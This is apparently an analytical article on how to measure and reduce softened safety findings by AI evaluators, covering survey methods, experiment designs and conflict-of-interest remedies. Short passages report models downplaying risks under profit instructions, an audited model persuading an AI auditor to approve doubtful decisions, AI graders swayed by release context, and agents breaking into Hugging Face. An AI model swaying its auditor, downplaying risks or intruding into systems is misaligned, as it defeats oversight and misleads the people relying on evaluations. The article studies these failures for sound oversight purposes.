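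A noisy method can still be better than a precise one if it gets more honest answers. Suppose that half of those who softened a finding would deny it when asked directly, and that Warner's method made everyone honest. With 100 respondents, the direct estimate would typically be wrong by about 10.4 points (root mean square error), nearly all of it from the false denials. Warner's would be wrong by about 9.5 points, only a slight improvement even with everyone answering honestly. With 400 respondents, the direct estimate would still be wrong by about 10 points, but Warner's by only about 5. A survey of a single developer's evaluators would probably be too small to benefit.

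### Tests with known answers

Most studies of these techniques compare them with direct questions and assume that the higher figure is closer to the truth, because people tend to under-report bad behaviour. Of the 45 crosswise studies that Sagoe and colleagues reviewed, 39 relied on this assumption. The crosswise model gave higher estimates than direct questions, especially for more sensitive behaviour, and the reviewers concluded that it was superior. But random answers also raise the estimate when the true rate is low. Only one of the 45 studies checked the results against what individual respondents had done, and only one sampled employees.

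For the study with the individual check, Höglinger and Jann recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed results from 6,152 of them. Each could win $2 in one of two dice games. In the first, participants predicted a roll in their heads and then reported whether they had been right. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had cheated, but only one in six should have won by luck. In the second, participants had to roll a six to win, and the website recorded the roll. Höglinger and Jann then asked participants whether they had reported honestly, using either a direct question or one of three indirect techniques.

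| | Prediction game | Roll-a-six game |
|---|---|---|
| True share who cheated | about 25% | about 5% |
| Estimate from direct question | under 5% | about 5% |
| Estimate from crosswise model | just over 15% | about 8 points too high |
| Honest participants whom the crosswise model counted as cheats | 10.7% | 11.9% |

In the prediction game, the crosswise estimate was closest to the truth, but partly because it counted some honest people as cheaters. Almost 30% of the cheaters admitted cheating under the crosswise model, compared with 10% under the direct question. Their admissions contributed about 7 points to the crosswise estimate. Another 8 points came from honest people who had apparently misread the instructions or answered carelessly.

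The other two techniques, both variants of randomised response, avoided this problem but didn't get significantly more cheats to confess. Höglinger and Jann concluded that none of the three did better overall than asking directly. They did not test Warner's original version of randomised response.

False positives on this scale would be a serious problem in a survey of evaluators. Even if none of them had ever softened a finding, a crosswise survey might produce an estimate of about 11%, and a newspaper could accurately report that a survey using a peer-reviewed method found that one in nine evaluators had softened findings. The false-positive rate might be lower among evaluators because they are used to reading technical instructions. They also have more to fear than anonymous workers with $2 at stake, so they might value the protection more.

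Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) defend the crosswise model in *More than random responding*, where they argue that its higher estimates don't come only from random answers. In *Nothing but the truth?*, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021) asked 1,946 students about risky behaviour on the road and told some of them to make themselves look good. This instruction badly distorted the answers to a direct question but left the crosswise estimate unchanged. That would be useful with evaluators who want to protect their employer's reputation. But the true rate was unknown, so although the experiment shows that the method is hard to fake, it doesn't show that the estimate was right.

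List experiments may do worse than randomised response. Atsusaka and Stevenson cite a 2016 validation study by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro in which randomised response estimated a known true figure with less bias and more precision than a list experiment. This is hard to reconcile with the dice games unless the results depend a lot on the topic, the respondents and how well researchers explain the procedure.

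### Paying people to be honest

None of these techniques gives anyone a positive reason to tell the truth. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tried to supply one in a well-known survey that asked psychologists whether they had ever used various questionable research practices, many of which resemble shading. They scored the answers using Bayesian truth serum, a method Prelec had developed. The higher a respondent's answers scored for truthfulness, the more money went to a charity of the respondent's choice, according to *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis*.

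The method can't check whether an individual answer is true. It asks each person for two things: her own answer, and her prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* gives the formula for the score:

score = log(actual share/average predicted share)

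The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose 20% of evaluators say they have softened a finding, and the average prediction was 10%. "Yes" then scores log(2), or about 0.69. The other 80% say no, and if the average prediction for that answer was 89%, "no" scores about −0.11. Each person receives a second score for the accuracy of her own prediction, so she has no reason to make one up.

An evaluator who has softened a finding will probably take her own case as a sign that this happens more often than people think, so she should expect more "yes" answers than people predict. Someone who has never softened a finding should likewise expect more "no" answers than people predict. Each therefore expects the truthful answer to score best, provided that other people also answer truthfully.

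This method could help with people who would otherwise click through without thinking. It does little for an evaluator who fears dismissal, since her "yes" is still a confession and a charity donation won't replace her salary. Researchers would have to combine it with strong anonymity. Respondents would also have to believe that honesty maximises the score, and few would check the mathematics.

The predictions may be useful in themselves, because an evaluator can estimate how often her colleagues soften findings without confessing to anything herself. The psychologists also gave estimates for their colleagues. In a small field, though, one notorious case can shape everybody's estimate, so estimates from 30 people who have heard the same story aren't evidence of 30 cases.

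The main dispute about the survey of psychologists is over what an admission means. Fiedler and Schwarz objected that readers were confusing the share of people who had ever used a practice with how often it happens. Suppose 100 evaluators have each written 20 findings, and 40 of them admit to having softened a finding at least once. If each of the 40 softened just one, 2% of all the findings are affected. If each softened half of their findings, 20% are affected. Fiedler and Schwarz therefore also asked how often people used each practice.

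Their own admission rates were slightly lower than in the original survey. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* treats this as broad confirmation, because publicity about the first survey had probably made psychologists more wary. That is plausible, but lower rates could also mean that the original figures were too high or that researchers had started behaving better.

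Researchers can also describe an imaginary case instead of asking for a confession. *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* reports on 198 PhD candidates at a Dutch university who read short scenarios about practices such as leaving out relevant results. The scenarios varied the amount of pressure and whether it came from peers or senior figures. An evaluator could answer such questions without breaking a confidentiality agreement, but what she thinks she would do may differ from what she has done.

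### Surveys of people who work in AI

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing shares. The headline mentions only safety, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so an engineer who didn't challenge an exaggerated sales claim would count. The figures shouldn't be read as a rate for safety evaluators, and they are of little use without good evidence of how the agency found its respondents and checked where they worked.

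The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has a more carefully designed survey. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take it, and an ethics board at Coventry University approved it. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. AIWI asks what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they can use. These topics are close to the issue of softened findings, but AIWI doesn't mention that issue in its description of the survey.

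AIWI promises not to record internet addresses or use cookies, and stores any contact details separately from the answers. It tells people to use a personal device and a private network. Every question is optional, including the one about their employer. AIWI questions people anonymously but directly, without the cards or paired statements that would make an individual answer ambiguous. That may well be the right choice for a small population, because those techniques add so much noise. But an evaluator has to trust AIWI's promises, whereas using her own pack of cards would give her some protection even if the answers leaked.

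### Checking for insiders without identifying them

An open, anonymous survey can attract people who don't work at any of these companies. If 90 real employees answer and 20% of them say yes, ten impostors who also say yes would raise the result to 28%. AIWI describes four checks against this:

- It recruits through particular routes, which give a first indication of who is likely to be answering.
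- It monitors "metadata on survey completion" and odd patterns in how people move through the form.
- It asks trivial questions that only people inside these organisations should be able to answer.
- It removes contradictory responses afterwards.

These checks seem to conflict with the same page's promise of "no metadata collection". AIWI may mean that it records how people fill in the form but nothing about their device or connection. That would be reasonable, but a nervous evaluator could easily notice the apparent contradiction and close the page. The trivial questions may also reveal a respondent's employer, which respondents are free to leave out. For example, if only OpenAI's staff would know an answer, giving it shows that the respondent works there.

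The checks can't catch everyone either. A company's security officer who wanted to see the survey questions would pass every check. Without cookies or addresses, AIWI may also struggle to notice an employee who answers twice.

A better arrangement might use one organisation to check who is eligible and another to run the survey. The first could confirm that people work at a developer and let each of them draw a single-use code from a shuffled pile, without recording who drew which. The second could accept each code once. This would keep out impostors and duplicate responses without linking names to answers. However, staff would still have to identify themselves to the first organisation, and after OpenAI's dismissals in October, some might consider even that too risky.

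### Who would answer

AIWI says it will publish a report on its survey, but it doesn't appear to have done so yet. When it does, the main question will be who chose to take part. AIWI connects AI staff who have concerns with technical experts, lawyers and sources of funding, so worried employees are more likely to have heard of it and to want to spend fifteen minutes on its questions. According to Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, 100% of the insiders AIWI surveyed supported its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which would be surprising in a cross-section of staff.

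AIWI tells respondents that it doesn't rank companies, so they won't help or hurt an employer by making it look better or worse. But the same page says AIWI is building a coalition on AI legislation. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), which AIWI's founder wrote with two co-authors, argues that OpenAI policed its safety staff but not its own behaviour. Respondents can easily guess which answers would help AIWI. People who dislike its position may skip the survey, and some who share it may exaggerate.

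Fear can make a survey understate the problem, because the evaluators who have the most to hide, or who are most afraid of a leak investigation, may be the least likely to answer. So we can't assume that AIWI's results will overstate the problem, although they probably will overstate how many staff have concerns.

Other studies of AI staff and researchers have similar gaps. The non-profit Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 people about the risks of AI and has published 12, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It found participants through its own contacts and acknowledged that safety staff were over-represented, according to smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. A larger survey by AI Impacts received 1,489 answers to its question about human extinction, but only about a tenth of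 the people it contacted responded to the survey.

A survey's invitation can add to bias in who responds and how they answer. In *research request prestige tax quantifying epistemic silence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher asked junior AI safety staff to fill in a four-minute survey about self-censorship. The post first said that rank strongly predicts who keeps quiet and that silence was probably a serious problem in the field. Readers who agreed had more reason to respond, and respondents knew what the researcher expected to find.

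AIWI could make its results easier to interpret by reporting how many people it invited through each route and how many answered. It could also compare early replies with those that came only after a reminder. If people who needed a reminder reported fewer concerns, those who never replied might have fewer still. This is only a rough guide, because AIWI can't tell whether someone ignored its invitations out of boredom or fear.

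## How could an experiment show whether rewards change what evaluators report?

A survey might find that evaluators with more company shares soften more findings, but it couldn't show that the shares were the cause. Evaluators with large holdings have often been at the company longest, and they may work on the models closest to launch, where everyone is under more pressure. An experiment can separate these explanations because researchers assign the rewards at random, so the groups differ in other ways only by chance.

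### What a convincing test needs

Researchers would need:

- A true result that they already know. Without it, they can't tell a shaded report from an accurate one.
- Rewards that they assign at random.
- A report that matters to somebody. If nothing depends on it, participants have no reason to shade it and little reason to get it right.
- Participants who evaluate AI models for a living. Students have no professional reputation to protect and no practice at spotting broken tests.

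The pollution experiment in Gujarat came close to meeting all these conditions. By late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on AI developers' evaluators. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that firms that rank AI models have a conflict of interest if they also sell training data to the developers, but reports no experiment. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates how developers might capture their evaluators, partly with language models making the decisions. Participants in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) missed most of the deliberate flaws they were asked to look for in AI safety research, but the study did not randomise their rewards.

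### Three possible designs

A vignette study would ask practitioners how they would report imaginary cases, like those in the study of PhD candidates. A case might describe a model that scores just above a threshold after some doubtful runs. Researchers could randomly vary whether the evaluator's bonus depends on the launch and whether the launch is two days or two months away. Such a study would cost little, but it could only show whether rewards change what people say they would do.

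In an incentivised task, participants evaluate a model for real money. The researchers know the right answer because they planted a flaw in the evaluation beforehand. This design can show whether a reward changes what practitioners actually report, although the stakes are lower than at work and no colleague is waiting for the result.

In a field experiment, a developer randomly varies part of its own procedure, such as which evaluators review which teams' work or which reports a second team re-checks. Only this design uses real reports about real models. But no company will hand out shares at random, and it would be reckless to pay additional people for finding models safe, so a company would probably vary its protections against bias instead. If re-checks reduced false passes (reports that wrongly put a model below a threshold), the company would know that re-checks work, but not whether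 shares, deadlines or loyalty had caused the false passes.

The company would have to tell evaluators in advance which reports were likely to face a re-check. If it chose the reports only after evaluators had finished them, it would learn how accurate the reports were, but not whether the prospect of a re-check had changed what evaluators reported. The company also wouldn't know the true results for certain, since the team doing the re-check can be wrong too.

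### What people say they would do

The main worry about vignettes is that people may predict their own behaviour badly. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) tested this with students in Amsterdam in *To defy or not to defy*. An experimenter described an invented study of sensory deprivation, which he said had left earlier participants panicking and hallucinating. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading fellow students to take part, without mentioning the harm, and hinted at more paid work later. He then left the student in a room with a computer and some forms for reporting him anonymously to a research committee.

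A separate group of students read a detailed description of the situation and predicted what they and the average student would do.

| | Obey | Refuse | Report him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for oneself (138 students) | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Prediction for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| What students did (149 students) | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

Nine of the 14 people who reported the experimenter had also written the message. An evaluator could similarly sign off on a result and complain about it anonymously.

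Bocchiaro and colleagues conclude that imagined scenarios are a poor guide to behaviour in complex, unfamiliar situations, but accept that they may suit familiar ones. Evaluators know their own work well, so their predictions could be better than the students'. A vignette study also compares answers under different rewards, which can be informative even if everyone exaggerates their honesty. But if hardly anyone admits they would shade a result, a difference between the groups will be hard to detect. If 3.6% say they would do so without a bonus and 7.2% with one, researchers would need about 620 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

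### An evaluation with a planted flaw

Researchers could plant a flaw in the invented example of the 40 practice break-ins, where 20 successes would be a warning sign. They first run the model with working tools, and it completes 22. They then make one tool fail in some of the runs, which lowers the score to 14. Each participant receives the 40 transcripts, a draft summary giving the score of 14, and the means to repeat any run. Each then submits a score, a verdict on whether the model is below the warning level, and a one-paragraph summary. Participants who notice the failures and repeat those runs can find the right answer. The researchers should try the task on a few people first, because a flaw that everybody or nobody finds leaves no room for rewards to make a difference.

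A second participant plays the release manager, so that a misleading report has consequences for a real person. He reads only the evaluator's summary, estimates the chance that the model is above the line, and loses money if he releases a model that is.

Every evaluator gets the same fee for taking part, and the researchers randomly assign her one of three extra payments:

| Group | Extra payment |
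|---|---|
| Flat | £100 whatever she reports |
| Accuracy | £200 if her verdict is right |
| Pass | £200 if her verdict puts the model below the line |

Without the flat-pay group, a difference between the other two would be ambiguous, because paying for a pass might have made people lenient or paying for accuracy might have made them more careful. Paying for accuracy does seem to make people more careful. In the pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), people answering mathematics questions with and without chatbots were more accurate in 19 of 27 comparisons when they earned money for correct answers.

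The size of the payment also matters. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI, nearly all of which paid online workers. Most researchers who reported a base payment gave no reason for its size. £200 may be too little to tempt evaluators with high salaries, so finding no effect at that amount would be weak evidence about the effect of a million dollars in shares. Researchers could repeat the experiment with larger payments to see whether the effect grows.

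Each participant could also evaluate a second model with the opposite flaw, in which leaked answers have raised the score from its true value of 14 to 22. A careless evaluator would probably miss both flaws. If people in the pass group spot the leaked answers as often as everyone else but overlook the broken tool more often, the reward has probably made their scrutiny one-sided, which a run of low scores can't establish by itself.

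### Sincere bias or knowing misreporting?

The verdict and score show what an evaluator reported, and the release manager's estimate shows what impression the evaluator's wording gave. Two summaries might both give the true score of 22, but if managers who read summaries from the pass group are less worried, those evaluators have worded their summaries more reassuringly.

To find out what the evaluator believes, the researchers ask her privately for the probability that the model is above the line. They pay her £50 × [1 − (*r* − *x*)²], where *r* is the probability she gives and *x* is 1 if the model is above the line and 0 if it isn't. She earns the most on average by stating her real belief. If she believes the probability is 90%, she can expect £45.50 for saying so, but only £27.50 for saying 30% to match a reassuring report.

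The next table shows how the researchers might use these answers. The numbers are invented.

| | Flat group | Pass group |
|---|---|---|
| All false passes | 20% | 35% |
| Evaluator privately thought the model was probably above the line | 2% | 10% |
| Evaluator privately thought it was probably below | 18% | 25% |

Here the reward adds 15 percentage points of false passes. Eight of those points come from evaluators who reported something they didn't believe, and seven from evaluators who held a wrong belief. The researchers can only compare the groups and can't say which of the 25% in the last row were biased, because 18% made the same mistake without any reward for it.

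Some evaluators might repeat their public verdict in private to avoid contradicting themselves, as the agents in the company-valuation experiment may have done. Deliberate misreporting would then look like sincere bias. To check for this, researchers could tell half of the pass group about the reward before they read the transcripts, and the other half only after they have recorded their private beliefs. The second half would learn about the reward too late for it to affect how they read the evidence, so any extra false passes must come from people changing their reports. If the first half produces even more false passes, the reward probably affected their reading as well.

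An evaluator can also come to a wrong belief without motivated reasoning. If she earns £200 for a pass, she gains nothing by repeating the strange runs, so she may stop early. The researchers can record which transcripts she opened, but they may not be able to tell whether she skipped the others to save effort or because she preferred not to know what was in them.

### How many evaluators it would take

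Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false passes from 20% to 35%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65)/0.15² ≈ 135

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 138. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

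| False passes in the pass group, if the flat group has 20% | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,094 | 3,282 |
| 35% | 138 | 414 |
| 50% | 39 | 117 |

The leading developers together may not employ 414 evaluators. Researchers could also recruit outside testers and former employees, or ask each participant to judge several models with different flaws. If each participant judges four models, and the correlation between any two of the same person's judgements is 0.3, each group needs 138 × (1 + 3 × 0.3)/4, or about 66 people. But after two or three broken evaluations, participants may start to expect a flaw and search for it.

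Recruiting even 66 participants per group would be difficult. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study of people who build AI safety benchmarks, reports trouble recruiting practitioners from industry. Its sample came mainly from professional contacts and replies to social media posts.

A field experiment would have a similar shortage of reports. If a developer releases six models a year and writes ten safety findings about each, the developer will need more than four and a half years to collect the 276 findings needed to compare two groups. By then it will probably have replaced most of its tests. Several developers could finish sooner by running the same experiment together.

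### When participants know about the study

Demand effects, which METR thought possible in Anthropic's staff survey, could distort an experiment too. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) measured these effects by deliberately provoking them in 11 standard economic tasks with about 19,000 participants. The researchers told some participants that they expected people to do more of something than normal, such as giving money away, and told others that they expected less. The two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers instead said that doing more or less would be a favour to them, the average difference was 0.6. In a game about lying, the difference was 0.04 when they stated an expectation and 0.60 when they asked for a favour.

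If 20% of evaluators report a false pass, the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4. A mild hint that shifts reports by 0.13 standard deviations would then change the false-pass rate by about 5 percentage points, and a blatant request that shifts them by 0.6 would change it by 24 points. The hint could therefore account for a third of a 15-point effect of rewards, and the request could account for all of it.

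Researchers can use the same cues to check their result. De Quidt and colleagues found that paying people for pressing keys, one of the tasks, increased their effort by 0.69 standard deviations. They estimated the lowest plausible effect by comparing paid participants cued to do less with unpaid participants cued to do more, and the highest by reversing the cues. The estimates ranged from 0.67 to 0.75 with mild cues and from 0.23 to 1.21 with strong ones, so pay increased effort even in the least favourable comparison.

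In the planted-flaw experiment, the false-pass rate might range from 32% to 38% in the pass group, depending on the cue, and from 18% to 22% in the flat group. The effect of the reward would then be between 10 percentage points (32 − 22) and 20 percentage points (38 − 18).

These cues deal with the wish to please the researchers, but most evaluators would presumably also like a published study to show that people in their job are honest. Being paid for a pass is so unusual that participants could easily guess the study's purpose and take extra care. That would hide an effect of rewards, so a finding of no effect would be weaker evidence than a finding that rewards matter. A less conspicuous reward might help, such as a bonus if the imaginary launch goes ahead on schedule, which an alarming verdict would prevent.

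### Concealment, consent and the employer

Researchers could instead hide the experiment's purpose altogether. Bocchiaro and colleagues did this, first trying their procedure on 92 students. In the main study, they told participants about the task, its risks and their right to leave, and revealed the deception afterwards. They then asked participants, now fully informed, to sign a second consent form and not to discuss the study with friends.

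This would be much harder with AI evaluators, who know each other and might warn those who hadn't yet taken part. People who have been deceived once may also be less willing to trust the next researcher. De Quidt and colleagues add that their cues stop working if participants are used to second-guessing what an experimenter wants.

A milder option is to describe the study truthfully without mentioning the hypothesis. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes how Dungan, Young and Waytz told 150 workers only that they were answering a workplace survey. The results resembled those of an earlier survey whose participants knew it was about morality. Researchers could similarly tell evaluators that the study compares ways of reviewing AI tests, that payments differ, and that they will learn the rest at the end. An ethics board would still have to decide whether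 that is enough information for consent.

Employees can't freely refuse if their manager asks them to join an experiment, and evidence that one of them knowingly misreported a result could end her career. Outside researchers should therefore hold the data and show the company only averages for large groups. Before seeing any results, the company would also need to give up any right to block publication. Companies that agree to these terms may be those that expect to do well, which would make the findings less representative of the industry.

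A planted-flaw task with invented materials needs less cooperation from companies, since evaluators could take part in their own time without revealing company secrets. Some might still need permission for paid outside work. A company could also avoid demand effects by running a field experiment without telling its staff. Secretly recording who misreports and publishing the results would be much more serious, though, than the procedural changes companies often make without asking anyone.

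### Language models as participants

Running the experiment on language models instead of human evaluators avoids the risk that participants will refuse to take part, warn their colleagues or lose their jobs. Models would also be a very cheap substitute for hundreds of evaluators if they responded to incentives like people do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a study that gave seven models vignettes with an honest option and a shortcut, under five levels of pressure. Data collection took one day.

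The most relevant experiment is in Eric So's *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), which asked eight models to review documents at Meridian, a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each document contained an ambiguous warning, such as a rising number of accidents, and a reassuring comment from a company expert. In some trials, the model's instructions also said that its "primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability". The same instructions told the model not to escalate routine matters or miss serious risks.

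Across 3,600 trials, including some with a second version of the profit instruction, this sentence and its accompanying text increased the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of cases without the instruction and in 60.5% with it. They also rated the same risks as less severe. The effect exceeded 15 points in OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini but was close to zero in models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba.

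This could have been bias or obedience. In a follow-up with four models, an instruction to pursue safety changed the rate of dismissal by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. According to So, models that were merely following instructions would have become more cautious. But the models may already have been treating safety as their main objective, in which case the instruction would add nothing.

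In either case, the experiment is a poor analogy for an evaluator who owns shares, because the language model was told to pursue profit but had nothing to gain from it. The closest human equivalent is an employee whose manager tells her to put profit first.

Language models can also produce effects that people don't show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison of models and people across 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that people had shown, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. At those rates, a simulated evaluator would be about equally likely to respond to a bonus whether or not real evaluators do, so a positive result would be almost no evidence that real evaluators respond to bonuses.

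Models may still help researchers prepare an experiment. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) proposes reading models' reasoning to find ambiguously worded questions before people answer them. Researchers could then avoid wasting scarce evaluators on confusing instructions.

Experiments on models are much more informative when they test an AI grader, a language model that judges another model's answers. Developers and researchers already use such graders in safety tests. The grader's instructions are part of the real evaluation, so researchers don't have to assume that the model behaves like a person.

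Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, gave three graders the same 1,520 answers and varied a sentence about the consequences of the scores. The largest effect was on one grader's marking of a set of borderline answers. It marked 33.1% of them as unsafe without the sentence, but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release to millions of users. A keyword search of that grader's written reasoning in 4,560 judgements found no mention of these consequences, so reading the reasoning would not have exposed the bias.

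Graders don't always err towards leniency. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that, on four of five datasets, a false hint that some work had failed turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones than a false hint that it had succeeded. Arguments from the model being evaluated can also sway a grader. In a small experiment in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an AI auditor wrongly approved none of 25 doubtful decisions when the model it was auditing couldn't reply. When that model could explain itself, it talked the auditor into wrongly approving 12% of cases without offering new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent reduced this to 4%.

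A developer could give its automated graders the planted-flaw evaluation thousands of times, with and without a launch date in the instructions. It would know the true result and could detect even a small effect of mentioning the date, without recruiting anyone. The findings would apply only to the grader and instructions tested, so the developer would have to repeat the experiment whenever it changed either.

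## Which arrangements make honest reporting more likely?

No experiment has tested a remedy on AI developers' own evaluators, so a company that wants more honest reports has to rely on evidence from other professions. According to the earlier inequality, the company can make results harder to distort, reduce what an evaluator gains by distorting them, or raise the chance that someone notices. Stricter methods and smaller rewards may also reduce bias that the evaluator isn't aware of, which penalties mostly can't deter.

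### Fixing the method in advance

Before anyone sees a score, a team can write down how many runs it will do, how it will score them, how much elicitation it will try and where the threshold lies. Committing to these choices in advance leaves the evaluator fewer defensible ways to get a reassuring result, though she still gains just as much from one. In the earlier example of a model slightly above the threshold, a team that could choose among three runs had a 51% chance of a reassuring score, compared with 12% for a team committed to pooling them.

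A plan made in advance constrains only the choices it mentions. Anthropic set numerical thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but not for the staff survey it mainly relied on. A team can also commit to a threshold that no model will cross for years, or to a scaffold it knows is weak. Sticking to the plan can even make a test worse, for instance if the model cheats in a way nobody foresaw. The best compromise is probably to let the team change the plan but require it to report the result under both the old rule and the new one. Anthropic did roughly this when it published both thresholds for its virus trial.

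### Sign-off and pay

If the manager who wants the launch also decides an evaluator's promotion, he can reward her for finding that the model lacks a dangerous capability without asking her to do so. Giving sign-off to someone outside the launch team removes that reward. The limited evidence is favourable. The expert panel that reviewed Boeing thought that changing who managed its authorised engineers had reduced the opportunities for interference. The new manager still works for the same company, though, and someone more senior may overrule him. Outsiders can't easily tell from a system card how far AI developers separate sign-off from the launch team.

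A developer could also pay its safety staff in cash rather than shares, as Carlsmith suggested. No developer appears to have done so, but Anthropic applies the principle to outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic's own evaluators, whose findings the outsiders review, may hold a lot of its equity. If owning shares is enough of a problem to rule out an outsider, it could presumably affect an employee too, though Anthropic could answer that it hires staff for their knowledge and outsiders for their independence. Cash pay would only partly solve the problem, because agents on a fixed fee in the valuation experiment still favoured their own side.

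*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, in either direction. This would stop auditors from going easy on a developer they hope to join soon. However, Kempf found that the prospect of a bank job made rating analysts more accurate overall, and that they favoured the particular bank whose deals they rated. If auditors respond in the same way, a ban on joining a developer they have recently audited would do more good than a ban on joining any developer.

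### Channels for reporting problems

An evaluator who sees a colleague slant a result needs a way to report it without risking her job. OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its agreements with departing staff. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises the policy as general and short on specific protections. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Anthropic was about to publish its own policy when the article appeared in late 2025.

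Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive through their internal whistleblowing channels and how they respond. OpenAI had not committed to this. The figures would show whether anyone uses the channels, though a low number could mean either few problems or little trust. Koch, who campaigns for such channels, also told Transformer that good ones reduce misconduct and catch risks early. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured their effect at AI companies.

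American government rewards could have a stronger effect, because they pay people to disclose. According to the law firm Debevoise's briefing *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the securities regulator can give a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a misleading safety claim to its investors could lead to such a case. If the regulator collected $50 million, the employee who reported the claim could receive $5 million to $15 million, far more than the $1.66 million in shares held by the imaginary evaluator.

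A whistleblower would need evidence that the company misled investors, and a defensible choice of scoring rule is unlikely to provide it. The regulator's payments to whistleblowers also fell steeply, to a total of $60 million in its 2025 financial year, and by March 2026 its current leadership had brought charges in only one AI-related fraud case.

### What outside evaluators depend on

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access, time and future invitations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

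SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had little time to evaluate OpenAI's Astra. AEF-1, a voluntary standard adopted by several evaluation organisations, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. Short external tests, like short tests inside a company, can give the developer a more reassuring result without anyone reporting dishonestly. SecureBio did disclose the shortfall. AEF-1 encourages such disclosure by including questions about evaluators' working conditions and conflicts of interest.

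Tests just before release may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that a model can do harm inside the company long before customers see it, and that the danger depends partly on the company's own monitoring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, so a test of the finished model could not have prevented the break-in. The argument is sound, but it also served the interests of Apollo, a non-government testing organisation. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, and OpenAI gave it that role seven weeks later.

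### Anthropic's first choice

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluations. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR reports that the partnership promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, and that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release about the evaluations. A harsh report from Faculty, the part of Accenture that runs the evaluations, could cost another part of Accenture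 money. Even if Faculty's evaluators don't care about that, Accenture's executives might, and they control Faculty's budget.

Tom's Guide also reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators objected to ties of this kind and asked that embedded evaluators have no other major dealings with the developer that hosts them. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter also asks for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Some of the evaluators who wrote the letter would benefit from a rule that excluded large consultancies, since they compete for the same work. The rule still makes sense, because Accenture's evaluators could lose goodwill in a separate line of business, however good their report is.

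Anthropic later said that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they assess. That may not exclude Accenture, which is large enough that it could survive without Anthropic's business but would still rather keep it.

### Who controls publication

Anthropic's Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had nonetheless sought significant control over publication, and that they wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of the talks.

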